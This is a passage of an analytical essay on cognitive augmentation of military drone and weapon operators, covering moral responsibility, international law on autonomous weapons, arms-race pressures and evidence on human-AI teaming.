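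4. The pilot's moral agency no longer has an independent influence on the weapon, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

Enemark borrows Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke's comparison of the future "cyborg soldier" to a minotaur, which has a human body and an animal's head. In this comparison, the machine does the thinking and the person acts on the result. The more hopeful image for human-machine teams is the centaur, which has a human head.

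The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the third. Feeling at one with something does not usually stop people from judging it. An experienced pilot may feel the aircraft as an extension of the body and so notice a fault in it sooner. It also does not matter in itself that part of the thinking would happen outside the pilot's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who think human decision-making can extend into tools and devices, and still expect people to be able to control the result.

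People's feelings about their own agency are also unreliable. In the muscle-stimulation experiment described earlier, people tended to feel that they had started movements that a machine had triggered. Kamienski reports that some patients with electrodes deep in the brain have felt the opposite, "like a machine" or an "electric doll", as if their actions were no longer their own. That feeling does not establish that they had stopped deciding what to do.

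People can also lose their independent judgment without feeling merged with a machine. The Patriot crews used ordinary screens and still trusted their computer too much. Kamienski cites a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 percent of the time, and calls this "cognitive surrender". How close a pilot feels to the AI is therefore a poor sign of whether the pilot is still judging it.

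A stronger version of Enemark's argument is that a pilot needs something to compare the AI's conclusion with in order to override it. A screen that labels an aircraft "hostile" also shows its height and speed, and the pilot knows that the label came from a computer. An interface might instead produce a sudden conviction that the aircraft is dangerous. If the pilot could not tell that conviction from their own judgement, and had no separate view of the facts, they could not check it. This would defeat tracking, whether or not the pilot felt at one with the machine. A possible remedy is to send the pilot facts through the interface and keep the software's verdict on a screen.

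Researchers could test for the loss directly if anyone built such an interface. They would put pilots in a simulator, plant some false labels that a careful person could detect, and compare two rates:

*independence* = share of wrong labels overridden − share of right labels overridden

A pilot who overrides 60 percent of the wrong labels and 5 percent of the right ones scores 55 points. One who overrides 5 percent of each scores zero and adds nothing to the software, however much in command they feel. If pilots scored as well with the interface as with a screen, Enemark's third step would be wrong, even if the pilots reported feeling at one with the AI. If their scores fell towards zero, Enemark's conclusion would be right. A pilot who scores zero is exercising little moral judgement, though the score would not measure every part of it.

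Enemark accepts that an interface might let a pilot step in sooner to save civilians, but thinks the ethical risks outweigh this benefit. Nobody can yet properly weigh the risks against the benefit, because both are hypothetical. Enemark's case for avoiding such interfaces is reasonable as a precaution, and it would be stronger if ordinary interfaces could do the same job.

### Tired, frightened and unaugmented

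Real operators are often tired, frightened or biased towards what they expect to see, so critics who compare an augmented operator with an ideal one can make augmentation look unfairly bad. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, whose account Wolfendale uses, includes extreme stress among the conditions that can temporarily exempt people from responsibility. If so, a treatment that reduces stress without dulling judgement might restore some of an operator's responsibility.

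Horowitz and Scharre make a similar point about a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning academics. The committee proposed that commanders should have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a stone cannot be called back once thrown. A standard that soldiers have almost never met does not help identify what is new about autonomous weapons. A rule that operators must be free of fatigue, fear and chemical influence would have the same defect.

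The fair comparison is between the same operator with and without the treatment, on the same watch. This comparison favours modafinil after a sleepless night, and would favour a headset that reliably countered drowsiness. It counts against a drug that makes the operator more willing to shoot, since the operator was better off without it.

An augmented operator may do better than a tired one and still not have meaningful control. A crew with ten seconds to decide and no wide picture of the airspace lacked meaningful control to begin with, and a drug that gave them an extra second might not change that.

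Ordinary failings also vary from person to person, which is why a second opinion is useful. If two operators each miss 20 percent of wrong labels, independently of each other, only 4 percent get past both. If both wear a device that pushes their judgement in the same direction, they may miss the same labels, and as many as 20 percent could get past both. An air force that augmented a whole crew might therefore improve each person's average performance but lose some of the protection it gets from having several people.

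### More capacity and more blame

Augmentation might also give operators more responsibilities. Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014), in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, argue that if safe, reliable and effective enhancers become available, people such as surgeons and pilots may sometimes have a duty to take them. Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber, in *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?*, distinguish the claim that people may have a duty to enhance themselves from the claim that those who do so take on further responsibilities.

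Both ideas depend on a link between what people can do and what others may expect of them. Operators are not to blame for missing that a track was an airliner if they could not have noticed it, but they may be to blame if a treatment had made them able to notice. The duty to take a treatment is more like the case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, an operator who refuses a proven remedy for exhaustion, insists on staying at the console and then shoots down an airliner could be responsible for having refused the remedy and stayed.

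But the argument requires treatments that are safe, reliable and effective, and no treatment tested so far meets that standard for rested operators. Modafinil comes closest for exhausted operators, but an air force that could send in a rested operator would have little reason to insist that an exhausted one take the drug.

Augmentation can also increase an operator's responsibility without increasing their control. If an air force uses up an augmented pilot's extra capacity by assigning more drones, the pilot is no more likely to catch a mistake but will face more blame for missing one. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn about this scapegoating.

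### When the operator cannot refuse

Defenders of military drugs can say that soldiers choose to take them and are therefore responsible for the effects, as a drunk driver is. Wolfendale doubts that the choice is free. Armed forces train people to obey and can demote or dismiss those who refuse, and military law already obliges them to accept medical treatment that keeps them fit for combat. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US regulators let the military waive the usual consent rules for two drugs still classed as investigational, which were meant to protect against chemical and biological weapons, and troops going to the war had to take them.

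Coercing an operator into augmentation does not automatically make their later decisions someone else's. Wolfendale distinguishes excuses from exemptions. A person who acts under threat may have an excuse but can still reason and act on reasons, whereas a person under hypnosis may be exempt because they lack that ability. An operator who is ordered to take modafinil and then correctly identifies an airliner has made the identification themselves, just as they would have if ordered to wear glasses.

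Pressure to take a drug matters more when the drug impairs judgement. An operator who took it freely and knew the risk can be responsible for the resulting harm because of that choice, although Wolfendale thinks they would still be less responsible than for a deliberate wrong. If a commander ordered the operator to take it, most of the responsibility passes to the commander, just as a driver is not to blame for a crash after somebody secretly drugs their tea.

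Deceiving operators about an augmentation damages their control more than ordering them to use it. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people make a way of deciding their own partly by understanding that it affects the world and that others may judge them for it. An operator who is ordered to wear a headset may still be able to do this if they know what it does and can report when it seems to be wrong. They cannot do it if they believe the headset only monitors fatigue when it also suppresses hesitation.

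## What do law and policy require when an augmented operator decides?

Current rules on autonomous weapons cover the weapon, its interface and the chain of command, but barely address the operator's brain. A dispute over an augmented operator would therefore depend mostly on older, more general law about war crimes, weapons and prisoners.

### American and British policy

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and it need not involve manual control. The directive also requires realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials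 must approve some kinds of weapon before development and again before use. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for an update to the Pentagon's definitions.

The British government's 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand.

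Neither policy mentions augmentation or sets a standard for the operator's mental state. A lawyer could argue that "appropriate" judgement requires an operator who is fit to judge, but would have to infer that requirement.

### The UN talks

States have discussed international rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) agreed on non-binding elements of a possible future instrument. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), summarises them. Under these elements, states should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, be able to stop the weapon where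 feasible, and guard against automation bias. They cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

Many operators in the loop fall outside these elements. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the agreed definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the Japanese report, the definition excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the timing. A pilot on a stimulant who picks each target and the moment to strike is therefore not using a LAWS, but one who sends drones to find and attack targets within an area may be. A brain–computer interface could make this distinction harder to draw. If a drone attacked whenever the interface detected a brief signal of recognition in the pilot's brain, lawyers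 would have to decide whether that signal was an intervention by the pilot.

For weapons that do meet the definition, the elements require "control and human judgement", where earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, reports that Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep the earlier order because "control" on its own need not be human. According to the article, Pakistan explained in 2025 that judgement means working out whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions, while control is the practical power to start, stop or change the attack.

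That distinction is useful for augmentation. A drug that made an operator readier to fire would damage judgement but leave control intact, while a jammed implant would damage control and leave judgement intact. But the distinction has little legal force so far. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate argues that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate denies that the phrase creates any standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

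*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from December, recommends training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. It contains nothing on fatigue, drugs or brain devices, and neither press summary of the final version mentions adding them. The changes mostly removed safeguards. 한겨레21 reports that the group deleted a requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain what the weapon does, and a ban on use when they cannot anticipate and limit its effects. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites an account, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours of talks.

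The convention's review conference endorsed the elements in November but did not open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates kept weakening the text overnight, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Russia refused the word "negotiate", so the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol, which any single state can block. Three weeks before the conference, in a UN General Assembly committee that decides by majority, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations, five voted against it, including the United States and Russia, and nine abstained.

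### An ordered stimulant and an unlawful strike

Suppose a commander orders an operator to take a stimulant before a night watch. The commander knows from trials that the drug makes people readier to take risks, but does not tell the operator. At 3 a.m. the software marks a bus as a troop carrier, and the operator approves a strike that kills 20 civilians. (The drug is hypothetical.)

The operator's liability depends first on what they knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack at civilians is a war crime. An operator who sincerely believed that the bus carried troops lacked that intent, whether or not they had taken the drug. Other courts may be stricter. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in the *Galić* case, and national courts can punish negligence.

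If the operator saw that the passengers were civilians and approved the strike anyway, they would need a defence. Article 31 of the Rome Statute excuses an intoxicated person only if intoxication destroyed their capacity to understand what they were doing, to recognise that it was unlawful, or to control their conduct. The defence is not available to people who became intoxicated voluntarily and knew or disregarded the risk that they were likely to commit such a crime. This operator took the drug under orders and did not know the risk, so that exclusion would not apply. But the defence would probably still fail, because a drug that makes someone bolder does not destroy their capacity to obey the law.

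English law leads to a similar result. In *R v Kingston* (1994), the House of Lords held that a man could be guilty of a sexual offence even if a drug secretly given to him had weakened his inhibitions, as long as he still formed the intent. Such a drug might matter more at sentencing, since the International Criminal Court can treat substantially diminished mental capacity as a mitigating factor.

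The defense of superior orders would not help the operator either, because the commander ordered the drug but not the strike. If the commander had ordered both, Article 33 would excuse the operator only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The drug might affect what the operator knew, but not whether the order was manifestly unlawful.

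The commander seems more to blame than the operator but may be harder to convict, because giving someone a risky drug is not the same as ordering an attack on civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted commanders who gave an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that carrying it out would involve a crime, but a somewhat higher risk of error during a night's watch would probably not meet that standard. If the commander wanted civilians dead and used the drugged operator to kill them, Article 25 would make the commander guilty of committing the crime through another person, even if the operator was innocent.

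Commanders are also liable under Article 28, on command responsibility, if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. An operator's honest mistake is not a war crime, so the rule does not cover it, even though the commander's own order made the mistake more likely.

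A military court might still convict the commander of dereliction of duty or negligent killing. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions would strengthen the case. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, which is hard to reconcile with knowingly impairing the person who verifies it. Under Article 91, the state would also be responsible for its forces' conduct and might owe compensation.

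A friendly-fire case in April 2002 raised some of these issues. A US F-16 pilot, Harry Schmidt, mistook a Canadian night exercise near Kandahar for hostile fire and dropped a bomb that killed four soldiers. Schmidt and his flight leader had taken dextroamphetamine, which the US Air Force issued for long missions. Defence lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired the pilots' judgement and that pilots could not realistically refuse it. The Air Force maintained that taking it was voluntary. It dropped the manslaughter charges, and in 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him. No court ruled on the drug argument.

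### Proving that the augmentation mattered

The British–German study notes that after a bad decision, it may be impossible to prove whether the augmentation or the person caused it.

Good data on a drug would not necessarily solve this. In the earlier illustration, an operator wrongly fired on 16 percent of airliners without a treatment and 31 percent with it. If the treatment only lowered the threshold for firing, 16 out of every 31 wrongful shots would have happened anyway. The chance that it made the difference in any particular case is therefore:

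(31 − 16) / 31 = 48%

A court would know that the drug had almost doubled the number of wrongful shots, but it still could not find that the drug more likely than not caused the particular shot at issue. A criminal case against the commander that depended on causation would fail, because it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The operator's lawyers could use the same uncertainty to argue that their client never formed the intent to attack civilians, so both the commander and the operator might be acquitted.

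More specific evidence would help. An air force could record every dose, take blood samples after an incident, keep the logs from a stimulation device, and test each operator beforehand with and without the treatment. But a person's response varies from one session to the next, so an earlier test is only a rough guide to how the treatment affected an operator during the incident. The air force would also hold most of this evidence and might not want to disclose it.

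### When an augmentation needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies long before any strike. It requires a state developing or acquiring "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Germany are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

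The protocol does not define "means of warfare". Lawyers generally take the term to include equipment that forces use to carry out attacks, as well as the weapons themselves. On that reading, the augmentation's role in the attack matters more than how deeply it alters the person:

| Augmentation | Review needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil on a long watch | Probably not | It keeps the operator awake but has no part in the attack itself |
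| Headset that counters drowsiness | Unclear | The case is stronger if the weapon is safe only when its operator wears one |
| Implant that transmits the order to fire | Yes | It does the job of a trigger |
| Interface that puts targets into the pilot's mind | Yes | It helps to determine what the weapon attacks |

The UN definition of LAWS might extend the duty of review to more equipment. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the final version refers to components "operating together". EJIL: Talk! points out that this could include parts of a network merely because they can contribute to targeting, and that states might then have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon. A headset that sent an operator's brain signals to the targeting software could be such a component.

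It is less clear whether a new interface for an existing weapon needs a legal review. The 2025 draft recommended a review of any change that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets, which could have included an implant for its operator, but the experts removed that clause. Article 36, which requires states to review new weapons, still applies, but a government could argue that a new interface does not make the weapon new.

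A useful review would test the weapon with augmented operators, but medical regulators would still need to assess whether the implant is safe for the operator.

### The captured pilot

Suppose a pilot with an implant ejects over enemy territory while still controlling five drones in flight. Article 42 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress. Its exception for hostile acts applies only once the person has landed. Read literally, the article protects the pilot during the descent even if the pilot is directing drones at the troops below. Nobody had reason to foresee this situation when the article was adopted in 1977.

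On the ground, Article 41 protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly intends to surrender, or is unconscious or too badly hurt to defend themselves. Such a person is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Because protection depends on what prisoners do, a captured pilot whose implant can still command a weapon is out of the fight until they use it. If the ability alone removed protection, a pilot with such an implant could never surrender.

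The captors cannot see a mental command, so if a drone attacks them, they may not know whether the prisoner ordered the attack, another operator did, or the drone was following earlier instructions. If the implant misread a burst of brain activity in an unconscious pilot as a command, the pilot would have launched an attack without choosing to, and it would be hard to call that the pilot's hostile act.

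Captors can normally solve this by disarming the prisoner, since Article 18 of the Third Geneva Convention lets them take military equipment. But Article 13 prohibits physical mutilation, and Article 11 of Additional Protocol I prohibits medical procedures that the prisoner's health does not require, so captors could not cut out a working implant just because it was dangerous. They could jam its signal or hold the pilot in a room that blocks radio waves, but a patrol in the field probably would not have the means to do either, and might be tempted to shoot the pilot.

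Designers could avoid much of the danger by putting the transmitter in a part the pilot wears outside the body. The pilot could then hand it over like a pistol, and the patrol would have a visible reason to believe the surrender was real.

### NATO and French limits on enhancement

In 2024 NATO adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement. Its published summary contains principles of responsible use, including lawfulness and accountability. These are political commitments and do not settle who is liable when a commander orders an augmentation that goes wrong.

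France has been more specific. In a 2020 opinion on the "augmented soldier", its defence ethics committee accepted research into augmentation but opposed several kinds, including genetic modification and any augmentation that would reduce a soldier's control over the use of force, impair the free will a soldier needs in combat, or prevent a return to civilian life. The committee also wanted doctors to weigh the risks and benefits beforehand.

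The stimulant in the example would break the first of these limits, because the commander knew it impaired decisions about force. The French opinion is advisory, so ignoring it would not in itself be a crime. But a prosecutor in a French court could use the opinion as evidence that the commander should have known better.

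## Does rivalry push armed forces to augment operators or to replace them?

France can tell its own forces to avoid drugs that impair decisions about force, but it can't impose this rule on a rival or make a rival wait for human approval before attacking. Both sides of the debate about augmentation expect pressure from rivals to change how armed forces fight, but they disagree about whether it will lead to better operators or fewer of them.

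### The pressure to keep up

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre asks how a country should respond if its competitors' machines make bad decisions but make them faster. He sees an incentive to speed up anyway. Share trading already runs in milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene, and has produced "flash crashes", in which programs reacting to one another drive prices down within minutes. Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates in the same way, with no authority able to pause it as stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly.

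A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that makes worse decisions faster. That depends on how damaging the faster force's mistakes are, since it may still lose if it wastes its missiles on decoys or shoots down its own aircraft.

The same pressure can favour either augmentation or replacement. Suppose software finds and identifies a target, and an operator then takes 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. A treatment makes the operator a fifth faster. These are the total times in seconds:

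| | Software takes 60 seconds | Software takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator | 75 | 16 |
| Augmented operator | 72 | 13 |
| No operator | 60 | 1 |

The treatment shortens the whole process by 4 percent with slow software and by 19 percent with fast software, so faster software makes a faster operator more valuable. But a force with fast software and no operator finishes in one second. A force that keeps its operator takes 16 times as long, and still takes 13 times as long with the treatment.

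### The case for better operators

In the UK Ministry of Defence study, the British and German planners argue that national interest may decide whether countries use augmentation, since those that don't may lose influence, prosperity and security to those that do. The two generals who wrote the foreword say that potential adversaries are already developing augmentation and will not observe the same ethical and legal limits. The planners want governments to decide whether to use it after hearing from ethicists and the public, and want states to talk early to avoid an arms race. UK Strategic Command (2021) compares augmentation with cyber warfare, in which those who can use the technology have an advantage over those who cannot or will not.

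In *Augmentation Nation*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) apply the argument to the United States. They think it should treat augmentation as a defence domain on a par with cyber or space. They describe China as quick to assess whether civilian research on brain interfaces has military uses, and Russia as more interested in drugs and brain stimulation. They expect augmentation to let a small force do the work of a large one, for example if a soldier could command a swarm of drones through a brain–computer interface. They also warn of a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

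The evidence cited about China and Russia is mostly reports of research and statements of intent. It does not show that augmentation has improved the performance of either country's operators. But fear of falling behind can start a race before anyone has augmentation that works.

The national-interest argument supports autonomous weapons as well as augmentation, because if a government must match whatever gives its rivals an advantage, it must also match weapons that fire without approval. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries might respond to augmented American soldiers by investing more in autonomous systems, which would increase the pressure to replace operators. A government that prefers augmented operators needs reason to think that people and machines are complements, meaning that better machines make good people more valuable.

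*Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) describes a case in which training operators improved results more than upgrading their equipment did. In the 1960s, American planners expected missiles to make dogfighting obsolete, so the military largely stopped teaching it. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, the US Navy and Air Force each lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Air Force then invested in better missiles and aircraft, while the Navy set up the TOPGUN school to give pilots realistic combat training. From 1970 to 1973, the Navy shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force did no better than before.

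This is good evidence that skill can matter more than equipment when the equipment is unreliable. But the Navy got its result from training, without altering anyone's brain, which suggests improving training before trying stimulation.

Herr also described how the payments company PayPal failed to stop fraud with a fully automatic system, then succeeded with software that helped people search the data themselves. Herr expected something similar in war, with one person perhaps controlling tens or hundreds of partly autonomous systems and needing more concentration to do it. In a series of Pentagon war games, the players who considered augmentation were less interested in strength than in perceptiveness, clear thinking under stress and the ability to manage with little sleep.

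Herr also argues that cyber weapons can turn autonomous systems into a liability. If an enemy feeds false positions to a ship's computer, a person on board may notice the error, while the compromised computer may keep reporting that all is well. An alert operator with an independent way to check the machine is useful even if the machine is better at every routine task.

### The case for fewer operators

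People have predicted for at least 25 years that machines would take over from military operators, and they have often been right about the trend but wrong about the timing. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that machines would leave people so little time to decide that armed forces might have to hand many decisions over. In 2000, a US Senate committee had set a goal of making a third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed within 15. The armed forces missed both targets.

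According to an article in The Cipher Brief, AI can shorten observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person decides, the decision cycle runs at "augmented human speed", orders of magnitude slower than machine speed. "Augmented" here means equipped with AI tools. A drug or brain stimulation would add only a little to that speed, since even the best multitasking trial found a gain of less than a third.

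The article argues for removing people only from contests in which speed decides who wins, above all in cyberspace. It accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel, where context and accountability matter. It notes that until recently people were in the loop because no machine could do the whole job. Anthropic describes its Mythos model as able to find and exploit unknown software flaws with little or no human input, so keeping a person in the loop has become a choice.

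The article also uses a case without AI to show how human approval can become a formality. Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and, to satisfy Pentagon rules on foreign access, hired Americans to enter the engineers' changes. These "digital escorts" were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, so making them more alert would not have helped much.

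Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, go further in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When they can't keep up, they eat some of the chocolates and hide others in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up.

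Hill and Gerras expect operators to behave in much the same way. More sensors, more autonomous weapons and denser networks will produce more decisions than people can make, and operators will improvise under the pressure of the backlog. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, defer to the AI without checking, or change the software's settings without permission, for instance by extending a deadline or letting it handle more cases alone. These shortcuts clear the backlog but give up some of the human control that operators are there to provide.

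An air force may use up an augmented pilot's extra capacity by assigning more drones, just as the supervisor would have sped up the belt sooner if Lucy had wrapped a third faster.

Hill and Gerras assume that operators cannot slow the pace at which decisions reach them. This is true in a missile attack, but much less so in their example, Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza, where the army could have employed more analysts or approved fewer strikes. They also offer little direct evidence for their prediction that operators would make unauthorised changes. The behaviour of Patriot crews and the accounts of Lavender's use do support their prediction that operators would defer to the machine.

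### People working for machines

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that people will stay on the battlefield but no longer be in command. Scharre had called human-machine teams "centaurs", with a person in charge. Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will be more like minotaurs, with a machine as the head and people as the body, an image that Enemark borrows.

They reason that AI has advanced faster at thinking than robots have at moving and handling things. A computer can track hundreds of targets and rank them, but a robot struggles with mud, stairs and a jammed gun. Replacing the officer who chooses the target is therefore often easier than replacing the soldiers who load the weapon. They suggest that planners have overlooked this because planners think mainly of aircraft, which meet few obstacles.

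Civilian employers have already gone some way in this direction. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what to ship and tells workers where to find it. Because the software assigns goods to whatever locations save time, workers could not find them without its directions. An artillery crew that loads and fires at targets a computer has chosen would depend on the computer in much the same way.

Infantry might end up taking orders from AI without anyone deciding that they should. The US Army has been developing a headset that displays tactical information and has asked companies for AI that can identify threats and suggest plans. If the AI is usually right and can detect more than the soldier, ignoring its advice will put lives at risk. Sparrow and Henschke expect soldiers to end up treating the advice as orders. They suspect that this has already happened with a US Army gun system that shoots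 down rockets and mortar shells. Scharre counts that system as a centaur because a person must authorise each engagement, but the computer is in charge if that person almost never contradicts it.

Such a force would have little reason to augment anyone's judgement. It would need people who are awake, quick with their hands and willing to follow the machine's instructions, and a stimulant might serve that purpose well. A brain–computer interface could carry instructions to the soldier instead of carrying the soldier's decisions to the weapon. Rivalry could therefore encourage augmentation and still reduce human control.

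Sparrow and Henschke find strong moral arguments in favour of minotaurs, since machines that choose targets well could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. They also think there is something wrong with giving a machine the power to send people to their deaths. But they note that generals, too, use soldiers as means to an end, which makes the objection harder to state.

They also admit that the contrast is exaggerated. A squad might take instructions from an AI that serves under a human officer, so whether a person is in charge depends on which part of the force one considers. Their claim about robots may also become outdated, because armed forces could replace the human body too if robots learn to handle rough ground and heavy shells.

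### Why AI might make judgement more important

A year before the minotaur article appeared, James Johnson argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). He thinks military planners have misread Boyd by treating the loop as a race. Boyd cared most about orientation, which depends on culture and experience as well as new information. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but war rarely repeats itself, the enemy tries to break whatever pattern exists, and there is almost no data on nuclear war.

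People can reason from a few clues to the most likely explanation, as Petrov did. They can also ask questions that have no correct answer in the data, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when to step back in a crisis. Johnson concludes that the spread of AI will make human judgement more important at every level of command, because a quick tactical decision can have strategic consequences that no software predicted.

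Johnson doubts that armed forces will manage this well. During a fight, junior leaders may have to judge when an algorithm is unreliable, whether its advice is ethical and how to reset it. Senior commanders will receive so much live data that they may be tempted to run the fight themselves from far away, which would give juniors less practice at making decisions. Johnson recommends better education and a balance between levels of command. Johnson values experience and intuition most, and no drug or electrical brain stimulation is known to supply them.

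These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Sparrow and Henschke predict what armed forces will do to win battles, while Johnson describes what they will need to fight wars sensibly. An army could hand targeting over to machines because doing so wins engagements, and then lack the human judgement it needs when an engagement starts a wider war.

Johnson also limits the argument to narrow AI, so how much of it holds depends on how general AI has become. An AI with general intelligence could in principle complete the whole loop without people, and Johnson finds it unclear what role they would then have.

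### What happens when people and AI decide together

The case for teaming assumes that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The pairs fell short mainly on decision-making tasks, and did better when creating something, such as a text.

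The outcome also depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI usually improved on the people. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person usually made the result worse. Vaccaro and colleagues give these two examples of accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
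| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Letting an operator override software can reduce accuracy when the software is already right most of the time. Suppose it is right 97 percent of the time, like the best system in the US Air Force's planning experiment. The operator overrides 60 percent of its mistakes, always with the right answer, but also overrides 5 percent of its correct answers. In 1,000 decisions, the operator corrects 18 of the software's 30 mistakes but replaces about 48 of its 970 correct answers with wrong ones, so the pair is right only 94 percent of the time. If the software were right just 80 percent of the time, the same operator would raise accuracy to 88 percent.

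Augmentation that helped the operator notice more mistakes would do little about this. If the share of mistakes caught rose from 60 to 75 percent, the operator would correct four or five more, and the pair would still do worse than the software alone. To match the software without catching more mistakes, the operator would have to cut needless overrides from 5 percent to less than 2 percent. As software improves, knowing when not to override it becomes more valuable than alertness. None of the trials described earlier measured whether a drug or brain stimulation helps with that.

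The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. If the 18 corrected mistakes would each have killed civilians and the 48 needless overrides only delayed a strike, a commander should keep the operator. With these figures, the operator is worth having as long as a machine's mistake does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless override. That is probably true of a planned strike on a building. It is less likely during a missile attack, when a needless override could sink the ship.

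The experiments in the meta-analysis are also a limited guide to war. They date from before mid-2023, most involved ordinary classification tasks, and nobody was trying to deceive the AI. Very few divided the work so that each partner did what it was better at, as human-machine teaming is supposed to do. In most, a person made every decision with the AI's advice, much as an operator approves a list of targets.

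### AI pilots against human pilots

Air combat offers a more direct comparison. In August 2020, DARPA held a flight-simulator contest between AI pilots from eight teams. The winner, from Heron Systems, then fought an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot and won all five rounds. The AI always knew exactly where its opponent was, which no real pilot does. It also favoured head-on gun attacks, which Air Force rules forbid in training because the aircraft could collide.

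In September 2023, an AI flew a modified F-16 against one flown by a human pilot over California. Safety pilots were on board the AI-flown jet but did not need to take over. DARPA has not said who won. The flights showed that an AI could fight a real jet at close range without breaking safety rules, but they did not show that it fought better than a human pilot.

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) reports that an AI called Swift won 15 of 25 physical drone races against three human champions. Swift needed about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots need about 220. If augmentation cut the pilots' time by a fifth, they would still need about 176 milliseconds, more than four times as long as Swift. But the pilots could often keep flying after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do.

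In these contests both sides know who the enemy is and what counts as winning. The results suggest that augmenting a person to manoeuvre better against a machine would be a waste of effort. They don't show whether the machine would recognise an airliner that had strayed into the fight.

### Are people still unrivalled?

In 2015, Herr expected the brain to outperform computers substantially at the highest-level tasks in 2030, and thought planning, intelligence analysis and command would almost certainly stay human. In 2021, the British and German planners called people "unrivalled (for now)" in general intelligence. Both assessments already look dated. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a famous geometric conjecture by Paul Erdős that mathematicians had worked on for 80 years. Software also beat the human planners in the US Air Force's experiment.

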